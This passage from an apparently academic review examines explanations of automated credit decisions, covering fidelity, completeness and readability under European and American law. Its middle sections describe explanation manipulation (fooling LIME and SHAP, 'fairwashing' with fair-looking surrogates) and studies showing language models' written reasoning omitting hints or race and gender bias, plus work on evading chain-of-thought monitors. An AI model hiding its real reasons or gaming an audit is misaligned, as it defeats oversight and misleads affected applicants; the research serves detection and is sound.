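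They conclude that truthfulness requires fidelity to the model, which seems right. They also conclude that it requires technical accuracy, meaning agreement with the original data, which is harder to accept. If a model is wrong about an applicant, an explanation can be faithful to the model or agree with the facts about her, but not both. Fidelity has support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires the procedure and principles "actually applied", and in the American commentary, which requires the factors the lender actually considered.

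Public authorities have long had a similar duty for decisions made by people. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues cite the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, for the principle that the reasons an administration gives must reflect its real reasons and motives. They also point to Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This information goes to the organisation that uses the system, not to the applicant, but a lender that buys its model will struggle to give her a true explanation if the supplier gave it a false one.

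The main argument for fidelity is that a person who receives an unfaithful explanation will contest reasons the model did not use. Suppose the lender takes its explanations from a poor surrogate and tells the applicant that she has moved house too often, a factor the model never considered. She collects ten years of bills to prove that she has always lived at the same address. The lender accepts the evidence, corrects its records and runs the model again, but the result is still 37. She still has no loan, and nobody has looked at the postcode penalty.

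According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, reasons help someone who wants to challenge a decision to prepare a rebuttal, let both sides estimate the chances of an appeal, and leave a record for whoever reviews the decision. False reasons are worse than none in all these respects, because an applicant who received no reasons would at least have known that she had to ask for them.

### Explanations made to mislead

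The errors discussed so far are accidental. Around 2019, researchers began to ask whether a company could deliberately produce misleading explanations, and found that it could do so fairly easily.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that both methods alter a person's data and record how the output changes. Many altered cases do not resemble real people. Random noise might, for example, turn three years in a job into minus half a year. A company can therefore train a detector to distinguish altered cases from real ones, then send real applicants to a discriminatory model and altered cases to a harmless one. LIME or SHAP then mostly receives the harmless model's outputs, so the explanation describes that model instead of the one that makes decisions about applicants.

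The researchers tried this on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. Their discriminatory models were deliberately crude and used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless model for the German data used the loan rate as a percentage of income. For the other datasets, it used one or two invented features unrelated to race. They trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table shows the results when the harmless model used a single feature.

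| | Harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important: LIME | The same: SHAP | Real cases still decided as the discriminatory model would: LIME version | The same: SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The deception worked almost perfectly against LIME, and every real person in the test still got the same discriminatory decision as before. In one COMPAS case, the weight that LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0, and an invented feature received 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. The detector misclassified some real cases as altered, so the company would have had to stop discriminating in up to a quarter of real cases. When the harmless model used two features, race was no longer ranked first in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. Slack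 and colleagues attribute this to additivity, the requirement that SHAP's contributions add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features.

LIME's measure of error would not have exposed the trick, because LIME calculates the error on the altered cases, and the harmless model did produce the outputs for those. Anyone measuring fidelity therefore has to specify the cases on which they compare the explanation with the model. For legal purposes, these should be cases like the applicant's.

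In the same experiments, race came back as the most important feature when the detector was too weak to distinguish altered cases from real ones, which suggested a remedy. In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (2021), Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja generated altered cases that looked much more like the real data and reported that LIME and SHAP became harder to manipulate. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack. More simply, an authority could have caught these particular models without explanations by comparing their decisions by race, or by gender for the German credit applicants, because the models still discriminated in real cases.

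Surrogates make possible a deception that is easier still. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues called it fairwashing, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. A company that fears an audit looks for a surrogate that agrees with its model most of the time but appears fairer, and shows that to the auditor. Their program, LaundryML, searches through lists of simple rules for those with the lowest value of

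(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here means the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable result. The company can appear fairer by increasing β, but this reduces the explanation's fidelity.

A surrogate may have to give up very little fidelity to hide a disparity between groups. Suppose 80 of the lender's 100 applicants belong to a majority and 20 to a minority, and the network approves 48 of the majority (60%) and 8 of the minority (40%). A surrogate that approves four more minority applicants but otherwise copies the network exactly would approve 60% of each group. The 20-point gap would disappear, and the surrogate's fidelity would still be 96%. If the minority were a smaller share of the applicants, fewer disagreements would be needed to close the same gap.

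In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how faithful a surrogate can be to a black-box model while being fairer than it. They used four datasets, four kinds of black box and four definitions of fairness, and repeated each test on ten random divisions of the data. Linear surrogates (logistic regressions) that were less than half as unfair as the model still had a fidelity above 92% on American census data about income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Taiwanese credit-card data.

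The Taiwanese figure is less impressive than it looks, because the models there already treated men and women almost alike, with a gap of only two or three percentage points. The COMPAS models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, which is probably partly why fidelity could fall lower there. But the fairwashed surrogates were generally not much less faithful than surrogates built without a fairness constraint. They also kept a similar fidelity on people they had not been designed for, and even on other models. An auditor who checks only the fidelity score therefore has little chance of noticing the fairwashing.

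The researchers suggested looking instead at the whole range of surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If some appear fair and others very unfair, the auditor learns that the company could have chosen whichever it liked. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2022) proposed examining how a surrogate's errors are distributed between groups. This would work well in the invented example, since all four disagreements concern the minority. However, the auditor needs the model's real decisions for this comparison, and a refused applicant doesn't have them.

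LaundryML also has a version for single decisions, which searches for a fair-looking rule list that matches the model's decision for one person. The list's fidelity for that person is 1, so they can't tell from the usual score that it may misrepresent how the model works. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues note that people who receive such explanations lose the chance to contest the decision.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

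All these experiments assume a company that sets out to deceive. But in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued that the person who gives an explanation and the person who receives it have conflicting interests in most situations where the law calls for one. A lender, for example, wants its refusal to stand, while the applicant wants to overturn it. Post-hoc explanations are also ambiguous, because they depend on the choice of method and its settings, and usually nothing shows which choice is correct. The lender can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best. Bordt and colleagues concluded that such explanations cannot achieve the transparency the law is meant to secure, and that other mechanisms would often serve the law's aims better.

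The lender could hide the postcode penalty without giving any false figures, by changing the group it compares the applicant with. Measured against the average of all applicants, the postcode contributed −4 to her score. The lender could instead compare her only with applicants from penalised postcodes, arguing that people should be compared with their neighbours. If those applicants have the same average income, debt and employment as everyone else, their average score is 50, and her contributions are −5 for income, −2 for debt, −6 for employment and 0 for the postcode. These add up to −13, the difference between that average and her score of 37.

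Wasserman Rozen and colleagues build on this argument. In their view, the duty to give reasons works in law largely because human decision-makers take more care when they know they will have to explain their decisions. The duty has no such effect on a model. They argue that explanations are still effective at making decisions more acceptable to the people affected, which is dangerous if the explanations are unreliable. They suggest that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though they admit that they have no alternative to offer.

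One can accept the premise about interests and still reject so strong a conclusion. The interests of lenders and applicants rarely conflict completely, since a lender makes money by lending and loses it by putting off people who would have repaid. Some false statements are also hard to keep up for long. If the lender writes that an income of 48 would have been enough, an applicant who returns with that income and is otherwise unchanged will find out whether this was true, provided the lender has not changed its model. European data protection authorities can also demand the model's details, which makes it riskier for a company to choose a baseline that serves its own interests.

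These replies work better against false explanations than against selective ones. The comparison with the neighbours contains no false figure for the authority to find. To rule it out, the law would have to settle the baseline in advance or require the lender to name every feature it used. An authority with access to the model can also change the postcode and look at the result, so it has little need for the lender's explanation. This supports at least one of Bordt and colleagues' points, that somebody other than the explainer has to be able to test the model where the parties' interests conflict.

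### The reasons that language models state

A language model can explain its own output, usually fluently and in terms that are easy to understand, but these explanations can be plausible without being true. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite an early study of GPT-4, which found that the model produced reasonable and coherent explanations even when its output was wrong or nonsensical.

Fidelity is harder to judge when a language model explains its answer in writing, because the explanation is neither a surrogate model nor a list of feature contributions. Researchers usually test it by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the stated reasons mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions,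 and justified it with step-by-step reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Unlike those models, later ones write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning also often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

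Arcuschin and colleagues reported much lower rates of failure in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), using a different test without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both, with an apparently sensible argument each time. They reported a rate of 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies are compatible, because a model may seldom contradict itself on ordinary questions and still fail to mention something that influenced its answer.

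In the fidelity test that most resembles a decision about a person, Karvonen and Marks had language models assess CVs that differed only in details indicating the candidate's race or gender (*Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, 2025). When the prompt included realistic information about the employer, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning discussed the candidates' experience and skills and gave no sign of these preferences.

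*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) qualifies these findings by distinguishing reasoning that a model needs in order to reach its answer from reasoning that accompanies an answer it could have reached anyway. If a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the steps have to contain much of the computation, and a reader can learn a lot from them. This is not very reassuring for credit or hiring, where a model can probably judge a short application form without writing anything down. Its written reasoning therefore need not contain what decided the outcome. All these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, and the exact rates may be quite different today.

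If a lender uses the four-feature formula to make the decision and a language model only to turn the result into a letter, an employee or a simple program can check the letter against the formula. The lender can then catch mistakes before the letter goes out, such as blaming the applicant's debts when she needed one more year in her job.

If the language model reads the application and recommends a refusal, there is no formula to compare with its explanation. Its statement that the applicant has not been in her job long enough is at best a hypothesis about what drove the recommendation. Without testing that hypothesis, the lender has no good grounds for telling her that her employment was the reason. It can do so by changing the application and running the model again many times, because the output may vary between runs. Suppose the model refuses her in 80 of 100 runs. With one more year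 of employment it refuses her in 75, and with a different postcode in 30. The postcode evidently mattered far more than her employment. A letter that named only employment would state neither the principal reason, which American law requires, nor the principles actually applied, which European law requires.

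## Completeness

An explanation can be faithful in everything it includes and still omit what a loan applicant most needs to know. It can be incomplete in three senses. Its attributions may lack additivity. It may lack coverage, omitting features that helped determine the model's output. Or it may describe the model fully but omit the rest of the decision process, such as where the data came from, which threshold the lender applied or what a loan officer did with the score.

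### Complete lists that leave something out

The lender's applicant scored 37, which is 17 points below the average. Her contributions of −6 for years in the job, −5 for income, −4 for the postcode and −2 for debt are additive. But the lender could merge them into two entries:

- stability of circumstances: −10
- finances: −7

These also add up to −17, but the first entry combines her job with her postcode, so she can't tell that the lender took account of where she lives. Even an explanation with a single entry, "your profile: −17", would be additive. Additivity guarantees that the entries account for all the points, but not that their labels are informative.

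Suppose the lender's letter names only the two features with the largest contributions, her job and her income. Together they account for 11 of the 17 points between her and the average applicant. But she needed only three more points for approval, and a postcode with no penalty would have given her five, so the letter omits a feature that could have reversed the refusal by itself. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, argue that an explanation must be both correct and complete for someone to reject a decision because it rests on a sensitive attribute such as gender. The letter is correct but incomplete, and nobody could use it to challenge the postcode penalty.

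Even the whole formula may explain only part of the decision. Suppose the lender automatically refuses applicants who score below 35, approves those who score 45 or more, and sends the rest to a loan officer. The score of 37 explains only why the officer saw the application. The applicant also needs the officer's reason, such as a gap in her bank statements. And if the figure for her years in the job came from an outdated credit report, she needs to know the source, because otherwise the next lender may make the same mistake.

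French law requires unusually complete explanations of how public authorities use algorithms to make decisions. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning*, describe a provision that lets a person ask how and to what extent an algorithm contributed to a decision about her. The authority must also tell her what data the algorithm processed and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to her case, and what operations it carried out. A special rule exempted Parcoursup, the platform that allocates places in higher education, from disclosing the weights and operations.

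### Additivity and the effect of a change

People often use additive attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers concluded that criteria with SHAP-type attributions close to zero had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions do not follow in general.

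A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender uses the number of credit cards someone has to estimate the probability that she will repay a loan, and that people are equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five cards. Here are three models the lender might have.

| Number of cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
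| Falling model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model that is flat around three | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The rising, falling and flat models each give a person with three cards a result of 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the number of cards is the only feature, so additivity requires an attribution of +0.2 in all three models. Yet a fourth card would raise her result to 0.7 in the rising model, lower it to 0 in the falling model and make no difference in the flat one. She can't tell from the +0.2 alone whether to get another card, cancel one or do nothing.

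Her attribution can also change when the model's outputs for inputs near hers do not. If the rising model gave 1 to people with one or five cards and otherwise stayed the same, the average would be 0.66 and her attribution would be −0.06, even though a fourth card would still raise the model's output for her from 0.6 to 0.7.

When a model has several features, additivity fixes only the total of their attributions, so the theorem also requires a property called linearity. This property applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, as the lender's original formula is. A linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the entire model, so the argument about credit cards applies to each feature. Only the method has to be linear; the functions can have any shape. SHAP is both additive and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients,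 which adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from a baseline to the case.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the person's value and that the baseline includes values beyond the changes she is considering, such as one and five cards in the example. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to combine any behaviour near her value with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

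Suppose someone then uses only the attribution to decide whether the model is rising or falling near a person. Bilodeau and colleagues take the probability that she answers correctly for the least favourable model of each kind, and prove that

probability for rising models + probability for falling models ≤ 1

Always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5. No rule for interpreting the attribution can achieve a total above 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to the feature at all.

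The theorem is about the least favourable models, so a lender's own model might be better behaved. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that for a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution can have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten ordinary neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For twenty cases from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted which direction would raise the output. A second test checked whether the output was sensitive to the feature.

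SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and the plain slope of the output did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although eight standard datasets can't show how often attributions mislead in actual lending.

The result does not hold for every model. For a linear model, dividing a contribution by the person's distance from the average recovers the weight, so the applicant's −6 for employment gives −6 ÷ (3 − 5) = 3 points for each year. This fails only for someone exactly at the average, whose contribution is 0 whatever the weight. The theorem as stated does not cover models built from decision trees, because their outputs change in steps rather than along slopes. These models still have the underlying problem, since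 a small tree could produce any row of the table about credit cards.

A complete explanation can also leave some questions unanswered. The slope of the model's output at an applicant's own values correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in those values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can get even this effect wrong, because they depend on how the model treats people whose values are very different from hers. But an applicant usually wants to know about larger changes, such as another year in her job.

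The direct way to test larger changes is to alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes by more than its inputs do, and ask whether a change of up to 5% in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. With one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect in five random trials (1 − 0.6⁵). With ten features at once, reaching a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can easily run its model that many times, but a refused applicant can't run it at all.

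The theorem also does not rule out using attributions to answer a different question. The +0.2 correctly measures how far a person is above the average, but it is a mistake to treat it as advice about what to change.

### How many reasons the law requires

The law is concerned with coverage, and its standards differ in how much they demand.

| Rule | Wording | What the lender would probably have to include |
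|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, as the Court of Justice interprets it | How all four features led to the refusal |
| AI Act Article 86 | the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision | The low score, how the officer used it and the gap in the bank statements |
| Regulation B | the "principal reasons" | The factors that counted most, usually no more than four |

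Bibal and colleagues distinguish four levels of explanation that laws may require: the main features, all the features, the way they combine in a decision, and the whole model. At the lowest level, European rules on online marketplaces require disclosure of only the main parameters that determine a ranking and their relative importance. Belgian insurers must disclose the criteria they use to set a customer's tariff, which Bibal and colleagues interpret as all the features. At the highest level, financial regulators can demand details of an investment firm's trading algorithms.

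They found the GDPR harder to classify. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities referred to the "criteria relied on" in a decision and to the "rationale behind" it. The lender could state its criteria by naming four features, but to give the rationale it would have to show how those features combined. Five years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, which is much closer to the rationale.

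The word "relevant" also limits the Court's standard. A postcode penalty that decided the case is surely relevant. But suppose the model also used the applicant's ethnic origin, and this moved her score by only a tenth of a point. Its use would barely help explain the refusal, but it would matter a great deal to whether the lender had used her data lawfully. Bibal and colleagues suggest this may be why some laws require all the features. A list of only the main features can't show that a forbidden feature, or a proxy for one, is absent.

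"Main elements" is a looser standard than "all relevant information", and the AI Act does not define it.

American law expects fewer reasons but is more explicit about how to choose them. The official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids the lender to leave out any scored factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. If there were five principal reasons, the lender should presumably give all five, because four is only advice.

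American law requires a lender to give reasons from the stage or stages that decided a refusal, but not to describe the whole process. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that were scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score fell in a band between approval and refusal, as in the example with the loan officer, the lender must draw on both stages.

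A lender that relies on a credit score when refusing an applicant must usually disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to the CFPB, the lender must still give the reasons for the refusal. The key factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for something the score did not include.

The commentary accepts two methods of ranking the scored factors, and they can produce different reasons. The first compares the applicant with all applicants, which ranks her job and income at the top and her postcode third. The second compares her with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those people on average earn 46, owe 6 and have three years in the job, and a fifth of them live in penalised postcodes, so their average score is 42. Compared with them, she loses 4 points for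 her postcode, 1 for income and none for the other two features.

A lender that gives two reasons would therefore write "length of employment" and "income" under the first method, and "postcode" and "income" under the second. The comparison with people who barely passed seems better suited to explaining a refusal, but the lender may use either. This weakens the ban on leaving out a principal reason, because the choice of method largely determines which reasons count as principal.

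### Who selects the reasons

The law could demand complete explanations, but for a black box this is hardly possible, since a complete and accurate explanation would reproduce the model. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that completeness is usually unnecessary as well. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, not everything that happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks a neural network that replaces an official should generally meet the same standard, especially as it is probably no more complex than a brain. A complete explanation would also obscure the reasons a person needs to judge the decision.

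Zerilli requires the short explanation to be accurate enough to predict what the system would do with other inputs, at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. A few features may be enough. He cites research on an American tool for assessing criminal risk. The tool used 137 variables, but its results could be predicted from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions.

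The comparison with people gives only limited support for short explanations, because the law often requires people to give much more than two or three considerations. Bibal and colleagues point out that a university can justify awarding a degree by stating that the student passed every course, but an authority that awards a public contract must explain why it preferred one bid to another. Judges have to state all the factual and legal grounds for a judgment and answer the parties' arguments. Fresz and colleagues add that the law does not require equal treatment of humans and machines, so it could require better explanations of automated decisions wherever these are technically feasible. They are sometimes feasible because a model can be tested in ways a person can't. For example, the lender can run its model again with a different postcode, but a loan officer can't forget the applicant and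 decide afresh.

Zerilli accepts that short explanations sometimes fail. If many features contribute equally to a result, a short list of them won't be enough to predict the system's behaviour, and a full list may be too long to understand. He also accepts that people may need a deeper explanation when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

A more serious problem is that the lender selects the reasons and can leave out the one most open to challenge. Zerilli imagines a tool that treats a person's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for picketing as signs of criminality. He is right that knowing this would be enough to contest the tool's decision, but the person would know it only if the explanation mentioned it. Zerilli thinks it is safe to assume good faith because such systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. Even if he is right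 about the model, a company with an interest in the outcome usually decides what goes into the explanation.

A loan applicant will find it hard to notice when a lender's explanation leaves out a weakness in her application. BankersOnline, an American trade site, advises lenders to mention every weakness, up to four, because an applicant is likely to think that anything unmentioned was not a problem. Someone who hears only about her job and income will probably conclude that her address did not matter.

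Zerilli's test of prediction could expose the letter's omission of the postcode. Anyone who believed the letter would predict that the applicant would be refused at any address, but the model would have approved her at an address in a postcode it didn't penalise. But someone has to run the test on her case. If the lender only had to show that people could predict most decisions correctly from its letters, it could still leave out the postcode for the applicants whose outcome depended on it.

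Fresz and colleagues suggest giving each person the most complex explanation they can understand, for example by letting them choose how many features to see. The lender would then have less control over what to include. A lender whose model used four features could name them all and say which mattered most, but one whose model used thousands would have to group them, and a group called "stability of circumstances" could hide the postcode again.

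An authority could check the grouping against a full list of features, but the lender would have compiled that list too. The legal scholars Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, cited by Fresz and colleagues, argue that somebody always mediates the information in an explanation, and that only disclosing the model itself allows unbiased scrutiny. On that view, the authority should ask for the model along with the list.

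## Comprehensibility to the recipient

An applicant who received the lender's model and a full list of its features would have everything an authority needs, but she might not be able to use any of it. Researchers either estimate comprehensibility from the explanation itself, for instance by counting its parts, or test people who have read it. Counting takes less work, but a low count often fails to predict what readers can do.

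### Counting parts and testing readers

For rule-based explanations, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues give the number of conditions as a typical measure of comprehensibility, with fewer being better. For feature attributions, *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) sums the absolute values of the weights. For text, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) uses a readability score expressed as an American school grade, and aims for grade eight or below in explanations to consumers.

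All of these are proxies for understanding. "Your profile lowered your score" is short and easy to read, but it gives an applicant no useful information. Counting features also treats them all alike, although most people know what "income" means and few know what "revolving utilisation" means. Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, therefore consider how understandable each feature is when choosing which ones a model should use.

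In a simulation test, people predict what a model will do. In one such test, described in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants saw a social-media feed and then guessed which of two other posts the algorithm would rank higher. In other tests, people try to spot a model's mistakes or complete a task. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should claim American Social Security benefits. Some received explanations that reflected how the benefits work, and others received empty explanations. The researchers then compared the chosen ages with the best ages.

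Asking people whether they understood an explanation is the easiest way to measure comprehension, but their answers are not a reliable substitute for a test. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of a university admissions algorithm in which showing people how the algorithm worked improved their test results but did not make them feel they understood it better.

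### Whether smaller models are easier to understand

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of the proxies, with four experiments and 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models predicted the same prices for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

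People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, as expected from the proxies, but people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula. A lender that prints a long formula in its letters might therefore give applicants a worse idea of how it decides than one that prints no formula.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a serious mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see this figure in the formula corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

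Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated the prices before they saw any model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The problem is therefore probably attention. The lender's loan officer may likewise read the formula carefully and overlook that the applicant's file lists three years in a job she has held for four.

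Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the first was more accurate. Participants had to work out which was which, using lists of between one and 19 features. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected how well participants did.

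Dinu and colleagues also gave some participants random numbers in place of an explanation. On the version of the data with more features, participants answered 69.5% of questions correctly with SHAP and 60.2% with the random numbers. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without useful information may have chosen the model with the lower displayed error. Without the random numbers for comparison, readers could easily have credited SHAP with the whole 69.5%.

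When people can see the whole model, a smaller one is easier to simulate. This is the only kind of understanding that the proxies predict. The experiments provide no evidence that a smaller model also helps people catch its mistakes or tell a good model from a bad one.

### How people read explanations of credit decisions

The people in these experiments judged prices, whereas a refused applicant is reading about herself. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a situation closer to hers. They trained a neural network on real data about credit lines secured on people's homes, and told participants that it scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. Most of the 316 participants knew little about AI or how such requests work.

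Half of the participants saw a chart of SHAP contributions for an applicant. The others saw a curve showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. For the imaginary lender's applicant, the curve for years in the job would rise by three points a year and reach the threshold of 40 at four years.

Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to only four. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, SHAP contributions show which two features mattered most but, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, not whether a higher value of a feature would raise the score.

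The researchers also tested two chatbots that people could question while learning to read the explanation, but not during the test. One chatbot only told them when a question went beyond what the explanation could show. The other also gave them a second explanation that answered the question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Contributions: answerable questions | Contributions: unanswerable questions | Curve: unanswerable questions |
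|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With a chatbot that stated the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With a chatbot that also gave a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People given only the explanation read the contributions fairly well but usually failed to notice what they could not infer from the chart. An applicant who reads "years in job: −6" may well believe she knows how another year would change her score.

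The chatbots clearly helped, although the study probably overstates their benefit. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice cases, and few refused applicants would do that on their own. They also spent about five or six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

Many researchers regard counterfactuals, such as "an income of 48 would have led to approval", as an easier form of explanation, but the evidence from user studies is less favourable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes them as easy for laypeople to understand, although it also reports an objection by Grote and Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable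 AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features. A 2023 study of 200 participants by Xuan and colleagues also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance, although participants were less likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them.

### Whose understanding counts in law

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires information to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" but does not specify who must be able to understand it. That could be the particular applicant, an average applicant, or a lawyer or technical expert acting for the applicant.

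In their guidelines on transparency, the European data protection authorities judge comprehensibility by whether an average member of the intended audience would understand. This standard is practical for a lender that sends thousands of refusal letters and can't test each recipient. But the right to an explanation belongs to the individual. An applicant who reads poorly or is unfamiliar with credit may not understand a letter that most people would, and she needs to understand it as much as they do to contest the refusal. The lender could write its first letter for the average applicant and give a simpler explanation, perhaps by telephone, to anyone who asks.

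If an explanation needed to be understandable only to experts, the lender could meet the standard much more easily and the applicant's lawyer could see more. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* weighs against such a standard, since the Court held that a complex formula is not enough by itself. In practice, an applicant who can't understand the letter also can't tell whether it is worth paying a lawyer to read it.

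Even lawyers may not understand an explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several kinds of explanation of a credit decision. From nine questionnaires and six interviews, they concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The sample is small, but the participants work on exactly this subject.

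Some scholars think Article 12 limits what a controller has to explain, since a long explanation is not concise. State and colleagues think it also strengthens the person's rights, because it requires information that she can use. On this view, a lender can't cite conciseness as a reason to leave out the postcode.

One document will rarely suit everyone who needs an explanation. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. The engineers investigating afterwards need a detailed record of how the car reached its decision, which would overwhelm a driver. The lender could similarly send the applicant a one-page letter and offer the formula and her figures as an annex.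 The letter would meet the standard of intelligibility, and a lawyer or expert could check it against the annex.

In the United States, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notices can serve their educational purpose only if consumers can understand where their applications fell short. The official commentary requires less, since it accepts "length of residence" without further detail, a reason that almost anyone can understand but few could act on.

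### Simplicity against fidelity

A shorter explanation usually has to leave something out, and a surrogate that does so will sometimes disagree with the model. For example, suppose a neural network behaves exactly like the lender's formula, and there are only 16 kinds of applicant, all equally common. Each applicant earns 60 or 45, owes 4 or 8, has been in the job for five years or one, and lives in an unpenalised or a penalised postcode. The network approves 12 of the 16 kinds.

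| The surrogate approves | Conditions | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| anyone with an income of 60, or with five years in the job | 2 | 14 of 16 (88%) |
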